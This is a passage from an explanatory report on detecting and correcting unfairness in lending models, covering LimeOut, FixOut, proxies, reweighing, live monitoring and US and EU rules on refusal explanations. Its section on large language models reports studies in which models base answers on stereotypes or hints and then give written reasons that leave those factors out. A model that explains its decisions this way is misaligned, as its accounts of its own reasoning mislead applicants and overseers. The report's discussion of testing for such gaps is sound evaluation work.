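The averaging is meant to protect accuracy, which can fall if the owner deletes every sensitive feature. Bhargava and colleagues tested this on the Adult census and German credit datasets.

| Data and model | Original accuracy | All sensitive features deleted | LimeOut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 82.65% | 81.97% | 84.18% |
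| Adult, random forest | 83.49% | 81.6% | 83.86% |
| German, logistic regression | 74.67% | 69% | 74.67% |

LimeOut matched or beat the original model's accuracy each time. But averaging several models often raises accuracy by itself, and the researchers did not compare LimeOut with an average of models that kept every feature. The drop to 69% on the German data amounts to only about 11 of the 200 people in the test set.

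The average has a more serious drawback, which is that most of its members still use any given sensitive feature when the list is long. Sex is missing from only two of the i + 1 models, the one that omits sex alone and the one that omits everything. The share that still use it is

(i − 1) / (i + 1)

With three sensitive features this is 2/4, or half, and with seven it is 6/8. In the earlier input-swap example, changing a woman's sex moved her score from 0.77 to 0.73, across the bank's cut-off of 0.75. If LimeOut halves the effect, the scores might become 0.76 and 0.74, so her sex still decides the outcome. The model that omits every sensitive feature would pass the test, but LimeOut averages its scores with those of the other models.

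In *Reducing Unintended Bias of ML Models on Tabular and Textual Data*, Alves, Amblard and colleagues (2021) ran into this problem when they tried to make classifiers of offensive tweets rely less on racial slurs and on words such as "black" and "white". Omitting the words one at a time worked poorly when there were seven, so they sorted the words into three groups and omitted one group at a time. LIME then often gave the words nearly half their previous weight, as the formula predicts for three groups.

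### How LimeOut decides that a model is unfair

A top-ten list is a weak test when the dataset has few features. Alves and colleagues used a stricter rule than the original, calling a model unfair if even one sensitive feature made the list. They repeated the test 50 times with different samples. The table compares their results with those expected from a random ranking.

| Dataset | Features | Sensitive features | Share a random ranking would flag | Share of runs LIME flagged |
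|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 20 | 3 | 89% | 76% to 100% |
| Adult | 14 | 3 | 99% | 90% to 98% |
| Law students | 11 | 3 | 100% | 100% |

For the law students, a list of ten features leaves out only one, so it must include at least two of the three sensitive ones, and the verdict would be "unfair" whatever the model did.

The researchers tried to choose the length of the list automatically. Their algorithm removes features from the bottom of the list until the shape of the weight distribution changes by more than a set amount, α. This mostly moves the arbitrary choice from the length to α. For random forests on the German data, with LIME explanations of randomly chosen cases, the method kept about ten features and flagged 49 of 50 runs when α was 0.5. When α was 3, it kept about one feature and flagged two runs.

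### Effects on group metrics

The first LimeOut experiments measured accuracy and reliance on sensitive features, but not how the models' decisions differed between groups. In *Making ML models fairer through explanations*, Alves, Bhargava and colleagues (2020) added metrics for these differences and three more datasets, covering US mortgages, Taiwanese credit cards and law students' bar exams.

On the German data, LimeOut generally reduced the gaps in approval rates and in equal opportunity, though not between foreign workers and others. On the Adult and law-school data, most metrics barely changed, and one got worse. On the mortgage and credit-card data, most metrics had looked fairly good before the correction, even for models that LimeOut had flagged as unfair. The researchers accept that reducing reliance on sensitive features "cannot ensure fairness metrics closer to 0".

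A successor, FixOut, accepts any method that ranks features. Alves, Bhargava and colleagues (2020), in *FixOut*, tested it with SHAP on the same five datasets. It also replaces the plain average with a weighted one. If c₁ to cᵢ are the sensitive features' contributions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, then

weight of the model omitting feature t = cₜ / (1 + c₁ + … + cᵢ)

weight of the model omitting them all = 1 / (1 + c₁ + … + cᵢ)

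Suppose sex has a rescaled contribution of 1 and marital status has 0.5. The model without sex gets a weight of 0.4, the model without marital status gets 0.2, and the model without either gets 0.4. Only the model without marital status uses sex, so sex affects 20% of the total weight, compared with 33% under LimeOut. The result for marital status is slightly worse than under LimeOut, because its share rises from 33% to 40%.

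Accuracy again stayed almost level, never falling by more than 0.3 percentage points or rising by more than 1.9 across all the models in both five-dataset studies. The group metrics again improved on the German data and changed little on Adult. But with SHAP, FixOut flagged all four models on the mortgage data, whereas LimeOut had flagged none of them until the researchers lengthened its list from ten features to fifteen.

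FixOut's results also show a proxy replacing a sensitive feature. In one Adult model, the absolute contribution of marital status fell from 2.57 to 0.16, while that of family relationship rose from 1.15 to 2.49, making it the most important feature. Family relationship reveals marital status and often sex. Bhargava and colleagues had written that LimeOut also removes features highly correlated with the sensitive ones, but family relationship was still among the ten most important features in their corrected models.

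### Why the gap can survive

A proxy can preserve part of a gap after the original feature is removed. Suppose a bank's records cover equal numbers of women and men, and the women default 10 percentage points more often. The only other feature is part-time work, which has no effect on repayment but applies to 80% of the women and 20% of the men. If the bank deletes sex and retrains the model, and the model predicts the average default rate for part-time and full-time workers, its predictions will still be 3.6 points higher for women on average.

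Four in five part-time workers are women, so their default rate is 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08 above the men's rate. For full-time workers the figure is 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02. The new model therefore adds 0.06 to the risk score of anyone who works part-time. The gap between women's and men's average scores is now

0.06 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.036

More than a third of the gap remains even though sex has an attribution of zero. If 95% of women and 5% of men worked part-time, the same calculation would leave a gap of 0.081, or about four-fifths of the original gap. The correction also harms men who work part-time, whose scores rise by 0.08 because most part-time workers are women.

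Real datasets usually contain several proxies, which together can be much stronger than any one of them. This helps explain why withholding sex as an input barely narrowed the gap in predictions on the Adult data.

Deletion can even make bias worse. Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues tested whether common corrections still work when the data change slightly (*On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, 2026). They used algorithms that infer which features influence which, but the algorithms often could not determine the direction of a link, such as the one between gender and occupation in the Adult data. The researchers generated artificial datasets from the different possible directions, then searched for pairs of datasets in which the same correction had different effects.

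Deleting gender lowered the equal opportunity difference by 0.13 in one version of the Adult data and raised it by 0.09 in another. The search was designed to find worst cases, so these results don't measure how often deletion makes bias worse. But they do show that a good result on one dataset may depend on relationships between features that nobody has established.

### Penalising the wrong reasons

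Some spurious signals have no column to delete. A hospital's tag is part of an X-ray, and cutting it out of thousands of images could damage them. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed leaving the signal in the data and penalising the model for using it. They trained neural networks to minimise

loss = prediction error + λ₁ × Σ (A × gradient)² + λ₂ × Σ θ²

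- The gradient, or rate of change with each input, is that of the log probabilities, added up over the classes.
- A is 1 where a person has marked an input as irrelevant to a particular example, and 0 elsewhere.
- λ₁ sets the strength of the penalty.
- The last term is an ordinary penalty on large network weights, θ.

Ross and colleagues used gradients because LIME is too slow to run on every example throughout training. In their digit-recognition test, one LIME explanation took about 1.5 seconds, while a gradient took 45 millionths of a second.

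For that test, the researchers added a small grey square to one corner of each image of a handwritten digit. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant and applied the penalty, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same level as a network trained on images without squares.

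Performance improved on data where the spurious signal was useless, which is strong evidence that the penalty can remove a known spurious signal. The user has to mark the signal, but not always on every image. In a simpler test with coloured pixels, marking 50 examples, or 0.2% of the data, was enough to change the rule the network learned, provided every training batch included marked examples.

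Choosing λ₁ is difficult because developers normally choose such settings by accuracy on validation data, and validation data from the same source as the training data will contain the same misleading signal. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the prediction error. If the penalty is much larger, the network stops learning the task and does no better than guessing.

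When nobody knows which inputs to mark, the researchers suggest training a series of models. Each new model is penalized for relying on the inputs that mattered most to the earlier ones, and an expert then chooses the model whose explanations make the most sense. On the digits, the second model already recovered normal accuracy, though some later ones used the squares again.

#### From spurious signals to protected attributes

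Ross and colleagues mentioned fairness only as a possible future use, and a penalty on gradients suits it less well. A gradient describes very small changes, but a column for sex usually contains only 0 or 1. Suppose sex, s, adds this amount to the risk score:

0.1 × (3s² − 2s³)

The gradient is zero at s = 0 and at s = 1, so the penalty is zero for every applicant, but changing s from 0 to 1 raises the score by 0.1. A network may not learn such a curve, but the penalty does not prevent it, and only swapping the value of s in the input would reveal the effect. Even a penalty that works perfectly does not stop the model from using proxies for s. In the hate-speech study, penalising attributions to identity words narrowed some gaps between groups but widened another.

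Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues, in *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal using Saliency Maps*, a 2025 study, asked how closely reliance and fairness move together. They trained networks to recognise smiles in photographs of celebrities, and treated wearing a necktie as the protected attribute. By selecting the training photographs, they made ties and smiles more or less strongly correlated. The test photographs had no such correlation. They then compared three kinds of correction:

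- One method adjusted only the decision threshold.
- Two methods retrained the network against an opponent. In the usual form of this technique, called adversarial debiasing, a second model tries to guess the protected attribute and the first learns to defeat it.
- Two methods removed artefacts, meaning irrelevant visual signals, by changing how the network represents them internally. One of these, RR-ClArC, penalises gradients in the network's inner layers.

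The two artefact-removal methods moved attention away from the tie and narrowed the gap in error rates between people with and without ties, although neither was designed to improve fairness. They also reduced accuracy somewhat. One of the adversarial methods narrowed the gap most, which makes sense because it optimised that measure directly. Adjusting the threshold did not change the heat maps.

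Sztukiewicz and colleagues conclude that when a model's attention shifts away from a protected attribute, its fairness improves, and vice versa. This is reasonable for a network whose bias comes from one visible object that fits in a rectangle, such as a tie, but signs of sex or ethnicity can be spread across a whole face. The threshold method is also an exception, because any improvement it makes in group metrics leaves the basis for the model's predictions unchanged.

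### Corrections that need no explanation

Reweighting, which researchers often call reweighing, changes how much each training record counts. The usual formula gives each record a weight of

(size of its group × number of records with its label) / (total records × number in its group with its label)

For the bank's 200 applicants, the formula gives these weights.

| | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
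|---|---|---|---|
| A, repaid | 80 | 0.94 | 75 |
| A, defaulted | 20 | 1.25 | 25 |
| B, repaid | 70 | 1.07 | 75 |
| B, defaulted | 30 | 0.83 | 25 |

After weighting, both groups have a repayment rate of 75%, so group membership no longer predicts the label, and proxies for membership become much less predictive too. The bank needs to know the group of each past borrower, but not of new applicants. The method assumes that the original difference in repayment rates should not affect decisions, which some people would dispute if the records are accurate.

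In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) tested reweighing and other corrections on 20,000 applications to an online lender in southern Europe. About 15% of the loans defaulted within a year. In this study, AUC measures how well a model ranks defaulters above borrowers who repaid, and the disparate-impact ratio compares a disadvantaged ethnic and socioeconomic group with other applicants.

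| Model | AUC | Disparate-impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| After adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |
| After reweighing | 0.011 lower than before | 0.85 |

The models never received the sensitive attributes, so LimeOut had none to remove. Even so, both uncorrected models in the table were well below the four-fifths cut-off. The logistic regression was unfair despite being easy to interpret, with an equal opportunity gap of 16.5 points.

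Alcarva's abstract does not link the reweighing result to a particular model. A loss of 1.1 points of AUC would lower the logistic regression's AUC to 0.723 or the neural network's to 0.781. In either case, the lender would misrank only about 11 more of every 1,000 pairs of one defaulter and one good payer. The adversarial result probably comes from one of the more complex models, because its AUC is higher than the uncorrected logistic regression's. The adversarially corrected model's decisions were also more equal than those of the uncorrected logistic regression.

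These are much larger improvements in a group metric than LimeOut or FixOut achieved on Adult, although the data and models differ. This is probably because reweighing and adversarial debiasing act on the link between group and decision, including through proxies, which omitting a column does not do. The results come from one lender, and a better ratio does not show whether the extra approvals went to people who would repay.

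Other researchers combine several corrections. *A Fairness-Aware and Bias-Resilient XAI Framework for Equitable Financial Decision-Making* describes FAIRE, a system that balances the data, reduces bias during training and then adjusts thresholds. On US mortgage data, its demographic parity score rose from 0.74 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect. The combined figure does not show which step helped most.

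Explanations can also point to training records instead of features. *Example-based Explanations for Random Forests using Machine Unlearning* (2024) presents a search for subsets of the training data that cause a model's bias. In the German credit data, the researchers found subsets of 5% to 15% of the training data whose removal eliminated all or nearly all of the bias on their chosen metric. Such a subset is a good place to look for wrong labels, but deleting it without checking could discard accurate records just to improve that metric.

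### Checks after a correction

The owner should compare the old and new models on records that played no part in the correction:

- **Group metrics:** Measure approval rates and error rates separately, with enough people in each group to rule out chance, because a correction can improve one and worsen another.
- **Input swaps:** If any part of the new model still receives the protected attribute, as in LimeOut, change only that attribute and count how many decisions change.
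- **Proxies:** Explain both models and look for features that have become more important, as family relationship did. Then test whether a second model can still guess people's group from the new scores. If the correction penalised one kind of attribution, use another kind for this check.
- **Spurious signals:** Test the model on data where the signal is absent or random, as Ross and colleagues did with the grey squares.
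- **Changed decisions:** List the people whose results differ between the two models, and check who lost a loan as well as who gained one.
- **Other data:** Retrain with new random seeds and repeat the tests on records from another year or region.

The last check matters even for corrections applied directly to decisions. Monjezi and colleagues tested group-specific thresholds in 15 combinations of dataset and model, and the effect on fairness held up across similar datasets in only five. In one failure, a heart disease model, the equal opportunity difference varied from 0.03 to 0.25. When they also shifted the overall rate of high incomes in the Adult data, deleting gender raised the difference by 0.24 in one version and lowered it by 0.26 in another.

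## Using explanations on models in service

A model that passes every check before launch can become unfair later because different people start applying, so its owner has to keep testing it on live data. Companies use explanations at this stage, but mostly to find technical faults. They more often use group metrics to look for discrimination.

### What companies use explanations for

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019). About 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and the other 30 described how their organisations used them. Most explanations went to machine-learning engineers, who used them to debug models. Feature importance was the most common kind of explanation, usually in the form of Shapley values. Few organisations showed explanations to the people affected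 by a decision.

The data scientists without tools hoped explanations would help them debug models, notice changes after launch, give reasons to customers and pass internal audits. Detecting discrimination was not among these goals. The audits tested whether a model was sound, such as whether a small change in an input caused an unexpectedly large change in the score.

Explanations can still expose spurious signals during debugging. Organisations told Bhatt and colleagues that explanations helped engineers find where a model disagreed with their own intuition or that of experts. Checking against intuition is a poor test for proxies for protected attributes, though, because they can look like sensible reasons.

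The aims had changed little by the time Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, in *Position* (2026), surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Twenty wanted to understand patterns in data, 20 to increase trust and 18 to debug a model, while only three mentioned complying with regulations. Eight had not checked whether their explanations were faithful to the model or had assumed they were. Even so, 26 found the explanations at least moderately helpful. The sample is small and includes academics, and satisfied users may have been more willing to answer.

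Records of what people ran are better evidence than stated aims. *Amazon SageMaker Clarify* (Hardt, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool in Amazon's cloud service that computes both group metrics and SHAP values. In the tool's first few months, customers' jobs divided as follows.

| | Evaluating a model | Monitoring a live model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group metrics | 15% | 21% | 36% |
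| SHAP values | 43% | 21% | 64% |

SHAP looks more popular than the group metrics partly because another Amazon product, which builds models automatically, started 54% of the SHAP jobs. If both figures cover the same period, the remaining SHAP jobs made up about 29% of the total, a smaller share than the group metrics. Neither of the paper's two detailed customer stories involves discrimination. The lender Zopa used SHAP to check a fraud model and show underwriters why it had flagged an application, and the German football league used it to explain predictions of goals.

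*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) reports that US consumer lenders commonly look for the features that contribute most to a gap between groups, then consider changing or dropping them. They do this because US law restricts practices that harm a protected group without a business need. Outside lending, tools are often poorly suited to the work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of 161 studies, found that companies increasingly adopt toolkits and guidelines, but that few of these are tailored to a particular product, industry or workflow.

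### Setting up a monitor

Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2021), in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, describe a companion tool that repeats Clarify's calculations on live data. A bank could use the two together like this:

1. Before launch, the bank computes its group metrics, sets a permitted range for each, and ranks the features by their average absolute SHAP values.
2. Once the model is in service, the software saves every application and score with an identifier, so that the bank can later add whether the person repaid.
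3. At regular intervals, such as every hour, the software recomputes the group metrics. It estimates a 95% confidence interval for each by resampling the data, and raises an alert if the whole interval lies outside the permitted range.
4. The software computes SHAP values for a sample of the new applications. It queries a separate copy of the model, so live decisions don't slow down.
5. It compares the new feature ranking with the original and raises an alert if they differ too much.
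6. Someone at the bank looks for the cause, then repairs the data, retrains the model or withdraws it.

The confidence interval helps prevent false alarms when there are few applications, but it can also delay a real one. Suppose the bank permits a gap in approval rates of up to 10 points either way, and the true gap is 18, with 60% of one group approved and 42% of the other. After 100 applications from each group, the interval runs from about 4 to 32 points, which is partly within the permitted range, so the bank gets no alert. After 1,000 from each group, it runs from about 14 to 22, and the software alerts the bank.

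Nigenda and colleagues tested the alarm on the Adult census data, where the gap between groups was 19.9 points. With about 2,000 records, it was almost always right. With about 200, it was right more than 80% of the time when the permitted range included the gap or allowed no gap at all, and slightly less often when the limit was 10.9 points. Their conclusion that 200 records were often enough is reasonable for a gap of 20 points, but a smaller gap would require many more.

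### Scoring a change in feature ranking

Both Amazon tools compare rankings with a measure called normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG. It is 1 if the order of the features hasn't changed, and a score below 0.90 triggers an alert:

nDCG = [ Σ a(f′ᵢ) / log₂(i + 1) ] / [ Σ a(fᵢ) / log₂(i + 1) ]

Here fᵢ is the feature that ranked i-th before launch, f′ᵢ is the feature that ranks i-th now, and a is a feature's importance before launch. The logarithm gives more weight to positions near the top of the ranking.

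Suppose the bank's original importances were 0.10 for missed payments, 0.06 for income, 0.04 for loan length and 0.02 for postcode. If postcode rises to first place and the others each drop one, then

nDCG = (0.02/1 + 0.10/1.58 + 0.06/2 + 0.04/2.32) / (0.10/1 + 0.06/1.58 + 0.04/2 + 0.02/2.32) = 0.130 / 0.166 = 0.78

| Change in ranking | nDCG | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | No |
| Postcode rises from fourth to second | 0.96 | No |
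| Income overtakes missed payments | 0.91 | No |
| Postcode rises from fourth to first | 0.78 | Yes |

An auditor would want to know that a likely proxy had become the second most important feature, but the score hardly changes. One reason is that the formula uses only the old importances, so the score doesn't reflect how large postcode's influence has become. Model Monitor can also track individual features, and a bank should set separate alerts for any it suspects are proxies.

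The model is the same as at launch, so a new ranking usually means its inputs have changed. The applicants may be different, or the bank may have started recording income by the month instead of the year. Nigenda and colleagues describe a lender that trained a model on applicants' ages and later made age optional on the form. In that case, a simpler check on the input data caught the change.

Attributions can be computed without outcome data, so they can reveal this kind of problem early. A bank that counts defaults over two years must wait that long to fully measure a new model's equal opportunity difference, but it can compute a feature ranking the same day.

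A change in ranking is not evidence of unfairness, because the formula doesn't include groups or outcomes. A model that was biased at launch and stays equally biased scores a perfect 1.00. In a recession, missed payments might rise in the ranking because more applicants have them, which could trigger an alert even if the model treated everyone properly. The overall ranking can also hide a large change for a small group, so a bank that knows applicants' groups should rank the features separately for each group.

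### Computing cost and missing group data

Group metrics take much less time to compute than attributions. Hardt, Chen and colleagues timed both on enlarged copies of the German credit data, using one machine for the analysis.

| Calculation | Records | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group metrics on predictions | 1,000,000 | 14 minutes | $0.13 |
| SHAP values | 1,000 | 16 minutes | $0.13 |
| SHAP values | 100,000 | 13.5 hours | $6.43 |

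The bank could spend the same 13 cents on measuring group metrics for a million applicants or on explaining the scores of a thousand. Using two machines cut the longest job to 3 hours 17 minutes. These are 2021 prices for a small model, and they suggest that a lender could afford to explain a sample regularly. But a random sample of 1,000 would include only about 20 people from a group that makes up 2% of applicants, so the bank should deliberately include more of them.

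Lenders often don't know applicants' race, so Blattner and colleagues estimated it from names and addresses using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname belong to a minority, so the odds that the applicant does are 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. If people from that minority are three times as likely as others to live in the applicant's area, the odds rise to 2, a probability of two-thirds.

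Mistakes in these estimates can hide a gap. If one person in five in each estimated group really belongs to the other, and the mistakes are unrelated to approval, the bank's 18-point gap shrinks to

(0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 42) − (0.8 × 42 + 0.2 × 60) = 56.4 − 45.6 = 10.8 points

The mistakes may be related to approval, because the method is likely to misclassify minority applicants who live in mostly white areas, and their finances may differ from those of other minority applicants.

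### Testing explanation tools on credit models

FinRegLab, a US non-profit research organisation, worked with researchers at Stanford to test whether commercial explanation tools help lenders. Blattner and colleagues used credit-bureau records for more than 600,000 people who applied for credit cards in 2011 and 2012. They built two simpler models with 44 features each and two complex models with 652 each. Seven companies applied their own tools to the models, and the researchers added free versions of LIME, SHAP and permutation importance. Nobody knew the true reasons for each prediction, so the researchers compared each tool's selected features with features picked at random.

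#### Explaining individual refusals

Each tool first listed the four features that contributed most to each refusal. The researchers then looked for another applicant with nearly the same values for those four features. If the tool had found the real reasons, the model should usually refuse that person too. In a second test, they changed the four features in the applicant's favour and checked whether the model would now approve the loan. The table gives average results for complex models.

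| How the four features were chosen | Similar applicants approved (lower is better) | Refusals reversed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest SHAP values that raised the risk score | 4% | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 2% |

LIME did little better than chance, but the comparison is slightly unfair to it. Two of the three LIME versions ranked features by absolute weight, so their lists could include features that had counted in the applicant's favour. SHAP also did worse when it ignored signs. But even with the best LIME version, 20% of similar applicants were approved, compared with 6% for the worst SHAP version in the table's first row.

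The best tool reversed only 15% of refusals. Many of the 652 features, such as the measures of late payment, overlapped, so changing four of them often left similar information elsewhere in the application.

#### Finding the features behind a gap

The tools also identified ten features that contributed most to the gap between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants. To test a feature, the researchers resampled the data until both groups had the same distribution of it, then measured how much the disparate-impact ratio rose.

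| How the tool chose features | Average rise in ratio | Tests in which it beat random features |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP importance and link to group | 0.17 | 98% |
| LIME or permutation importance, and link to group | 0.17 | 88% |
| Other methods | 0.06 | 19% |

LIME seems much more useful here than for explaining refusals, although the study pools its results with those for permutation importance. The LIME version first selected features correlated with group membership, a correlation that attributions alone don't reveal, and then picked those with the most influence on the model.

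Resampling also changes any features correlated with the one being tested, so the 0.17 is not the effect of that feature alone. In the logistic regression, equalising a random feature raised the ratio by 0.14, almost as much as the 0.18 for a feature the tools had identified. The tools had a clearer advantage on the complex XGBoost model, where the increase was 0.04 for a random feature and 0.12 for an identified one.

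#### Using the results to make a fairer model

Two companies recommended dropping the features that their tools had identified as causes of the gap. On XGBoost, the better of these attempts narrowed the gap but made the predictions much less accurate, and the worst reduced accuracy without making the model fairer. A third company suggested reweighting the training records, which had almost no effect. But Alcarva got a large improvement from reweighing at a European lender, so how well this approach works probably depends on the data and the details of the method.

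Automated searches worked better. One method trained the model for both accuracy and a small gap between groups, another added adversarial debiasing, and a third tried many combinations of features and settings. At one approval threshold, the original XGBoost models approved about 56% of minority applicants and 78% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.72. The fairest model from each search approved 10, 11 or 20 percentage points more minority applicants and 2, 0 or 8 points more white applicants, raising the ratio to between 0.82 and 0.88. These models also approved more applicants who later defaulted.

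The improvements held up on a second dataset with a larger share of minority applicants, which is encouraging for a model in service. But the researchers built their models quickly, had to hide some feature names from the companies, and estimated applicants' race. The study is better evidence about which kinds of tool work than about the size of a real lender's gap. It suggests using explanations to understand a gap and an automated search to reduce it.

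### When the model is a large language model

Some companies now use large language models to sort job applications, answer claims or summarise a customer's finances. Foundation models, which include large language models, made up 17% of the AI uses reported in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority.

Text input to a language model has no fixed columns to rank, so a monitor can't compare feature rankings from week to week in the usual way. Nigenda and colleagues convert each text into a list of numbers and measure how similar new texts are to the training texts. A drop in similarity shows that the texts have changed, but not which words matter or whom the change affects. The model may also change if an outside provider updates it.

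#### Attributions over words

With LIME's default settings, explaining one decision on a 500-word application would require a language model to process about 1.25 million words. If the provider doesn't reveal probabilities, the company must estimate them by repeating each query. For example, if 14 of 20 repeats give an approval, the estimated probability is 0.70, with a standard error of 0.10.

Treating each section of an application as one feature takes fewer queries. Removing ten sections one at a time takes 11, including one for the original, but doesn't show which words within a section mattered. The accuracy of word attributions is also in doubt. In the hate-speech study by Wang and colleagues, word attributions tracked unfairness much less closely for a prompted language model than for BERT.

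#### The model's own reasons

A company can also ask the model to explain its decision in writing, which takes little effort and produces fluent text. But the model generates this explanation the same way it generates any other output, so the explanation may not describe what determined the decision. Researchers can test this by changing one factor in the input and, if the decision changes, checking whether the explanation mentions that factor.

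*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) reports that, on questions designed to reveal social bias, models gave answers that fitted stereotypes and justified them without mentioning the stereotype. Later models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, did better but still left out a lot. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) describes tests that added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models may have different rates, and results for hints in exam questions may not carry over to decisions influenced by an applicant's race.

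In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested language models on hiring decisions, giving them CVs and realistic details about the employer. The models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12% between groups. They could also infer a candidate's group from clues such as the college attended, and their written reasoning did not reveal the bias.

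The company should investigate at once if a model's stated reasons include an applicant's ethnicity, but it learns very little if they don't. An input-swap test that changes names, pronouns and colleges in real applications is a better routine check. The company should repeat each query, since a language model can give different answers to the same text, and rerun the test whenever the provider updates the model.

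A company can also examine or change the model's internals if it has access to them, which customers of a closed model don't. Karvonen and Marks reduced the bias by finding internal signals related to race and gender and neutralising them. Banks are also interested in this kind of work. In the podcast *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026) interviewed two Barclays analysts about monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a network.

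## Giving reasons to applicants and regulators

US and EU law can require a lender to explain its decision when it refuses someone a loan, so it has less choice about how far to rely on explanations than when it debugs a model.

### The duty in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics, and entitles refused applicants to a statement of reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to send its decision. If it refuses, it must either give the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Writing that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score" isn't enough. According to the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored, and listing more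 than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

Lenders usually meet this duty with reason codes, which are short standard phrases such as "number of missed payments", each linked to one or more features. The software can look up where an applicant lost the most points on a points-based scorecard, but a lender using a black-box model first needs a method such as SHAP to estimate which features most affected the decision.

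Lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit even when their model is complicated. FinRegLab (2026) notes that refusal notices must "specifically and accurately explain the principal reasons", and that lenders may need to validate an explanation technique in the setting where they use it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, took a similar position on complex algorithms in a 2022 circular. The circular is only a statement of policy, but the duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B. The CFPB rewrote other parts of the regulation in April 2026 but did not change the rules on refusal notices, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an article by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group.

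### Federal guidance on complex models

Bank supervisors have separate guidance on managing models. In April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced its older guidance in a joint action with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (OCC, 2026). The consultancy CRA (2026) reports that the change also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit scoring. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so it does not cover a language model that sorts loan applications. An opinion article in American Banker accepted that the old framework did not fit such systems, but argued that removing it without a replacement creates a risk.

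The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. "Super intelligence" is the OCC's term for AI, taken from a recent executive order. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework covers credit decisions and lists explainability among nine factors a bank could use to classify a system's risk. In the framework, the OCC acknowledges that AI can make an outcome harder to explain and that a bank's legal obligations stay the same. The framework sets no enforceable standards, but Schroeder (2026) reports in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* that banks typically follow such guidance closely.

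Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that the OCC's framework does not address models that reject creditworthy people without a clear reason. *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), an article in NJTODAY.NEWS, reports that the group's Evan LeFlore doubted the credibility of any bank that cannot explain its model's refusals. LeFlore's colleague Phillip Basil added that the framework omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks, and that it is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate kind of risk. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, examiners should not require a bank to define a separate risk appetite for AI, but its board "may establish" one, which gives some support to the charge of inconsistency.

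The criticism about unexplained refusals is only partly fair, because Regulation B already requires lenders to give reasons, regardless of the OCC's framework. Better Markets has also called for guaranteed explanations of all adverse AI credit decisions, which would largely repeat that requirement. Its proposal for independent audits of lending models would add more, because an auditor could check the stated reasons against the model, which an applicant can't do.

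### The duty in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's credit too weak.

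The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this duty. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the applicant's.

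The Court's suggestion is closer to changing an input and checking the new score than to listing LIME weights or SHAP values. The words "actually applied" also make fidelity a legal concern. If a local surrogate fits the model badly near the applicant, its weights describe principles the model did not apply.

The GDPR right is limited to decisions based solely on automated processing, but the Court ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes using the output of a high-risk system, a category that includes systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. Someone who considers that such a decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation that made it for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of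 the decision. This right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

As adopted in 2024, the Act made Article 86 applicable from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules on high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The delay would cover the rules that classify a system as high-risk, on which the Article 86 right depends, but not Article 86 itself. So whether a refused applicant can already use Article 86 depends on the final form of that amendment. Lenders can check the dates in Article 113 of the current consolidated text.

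### From attributions to a refusal letter

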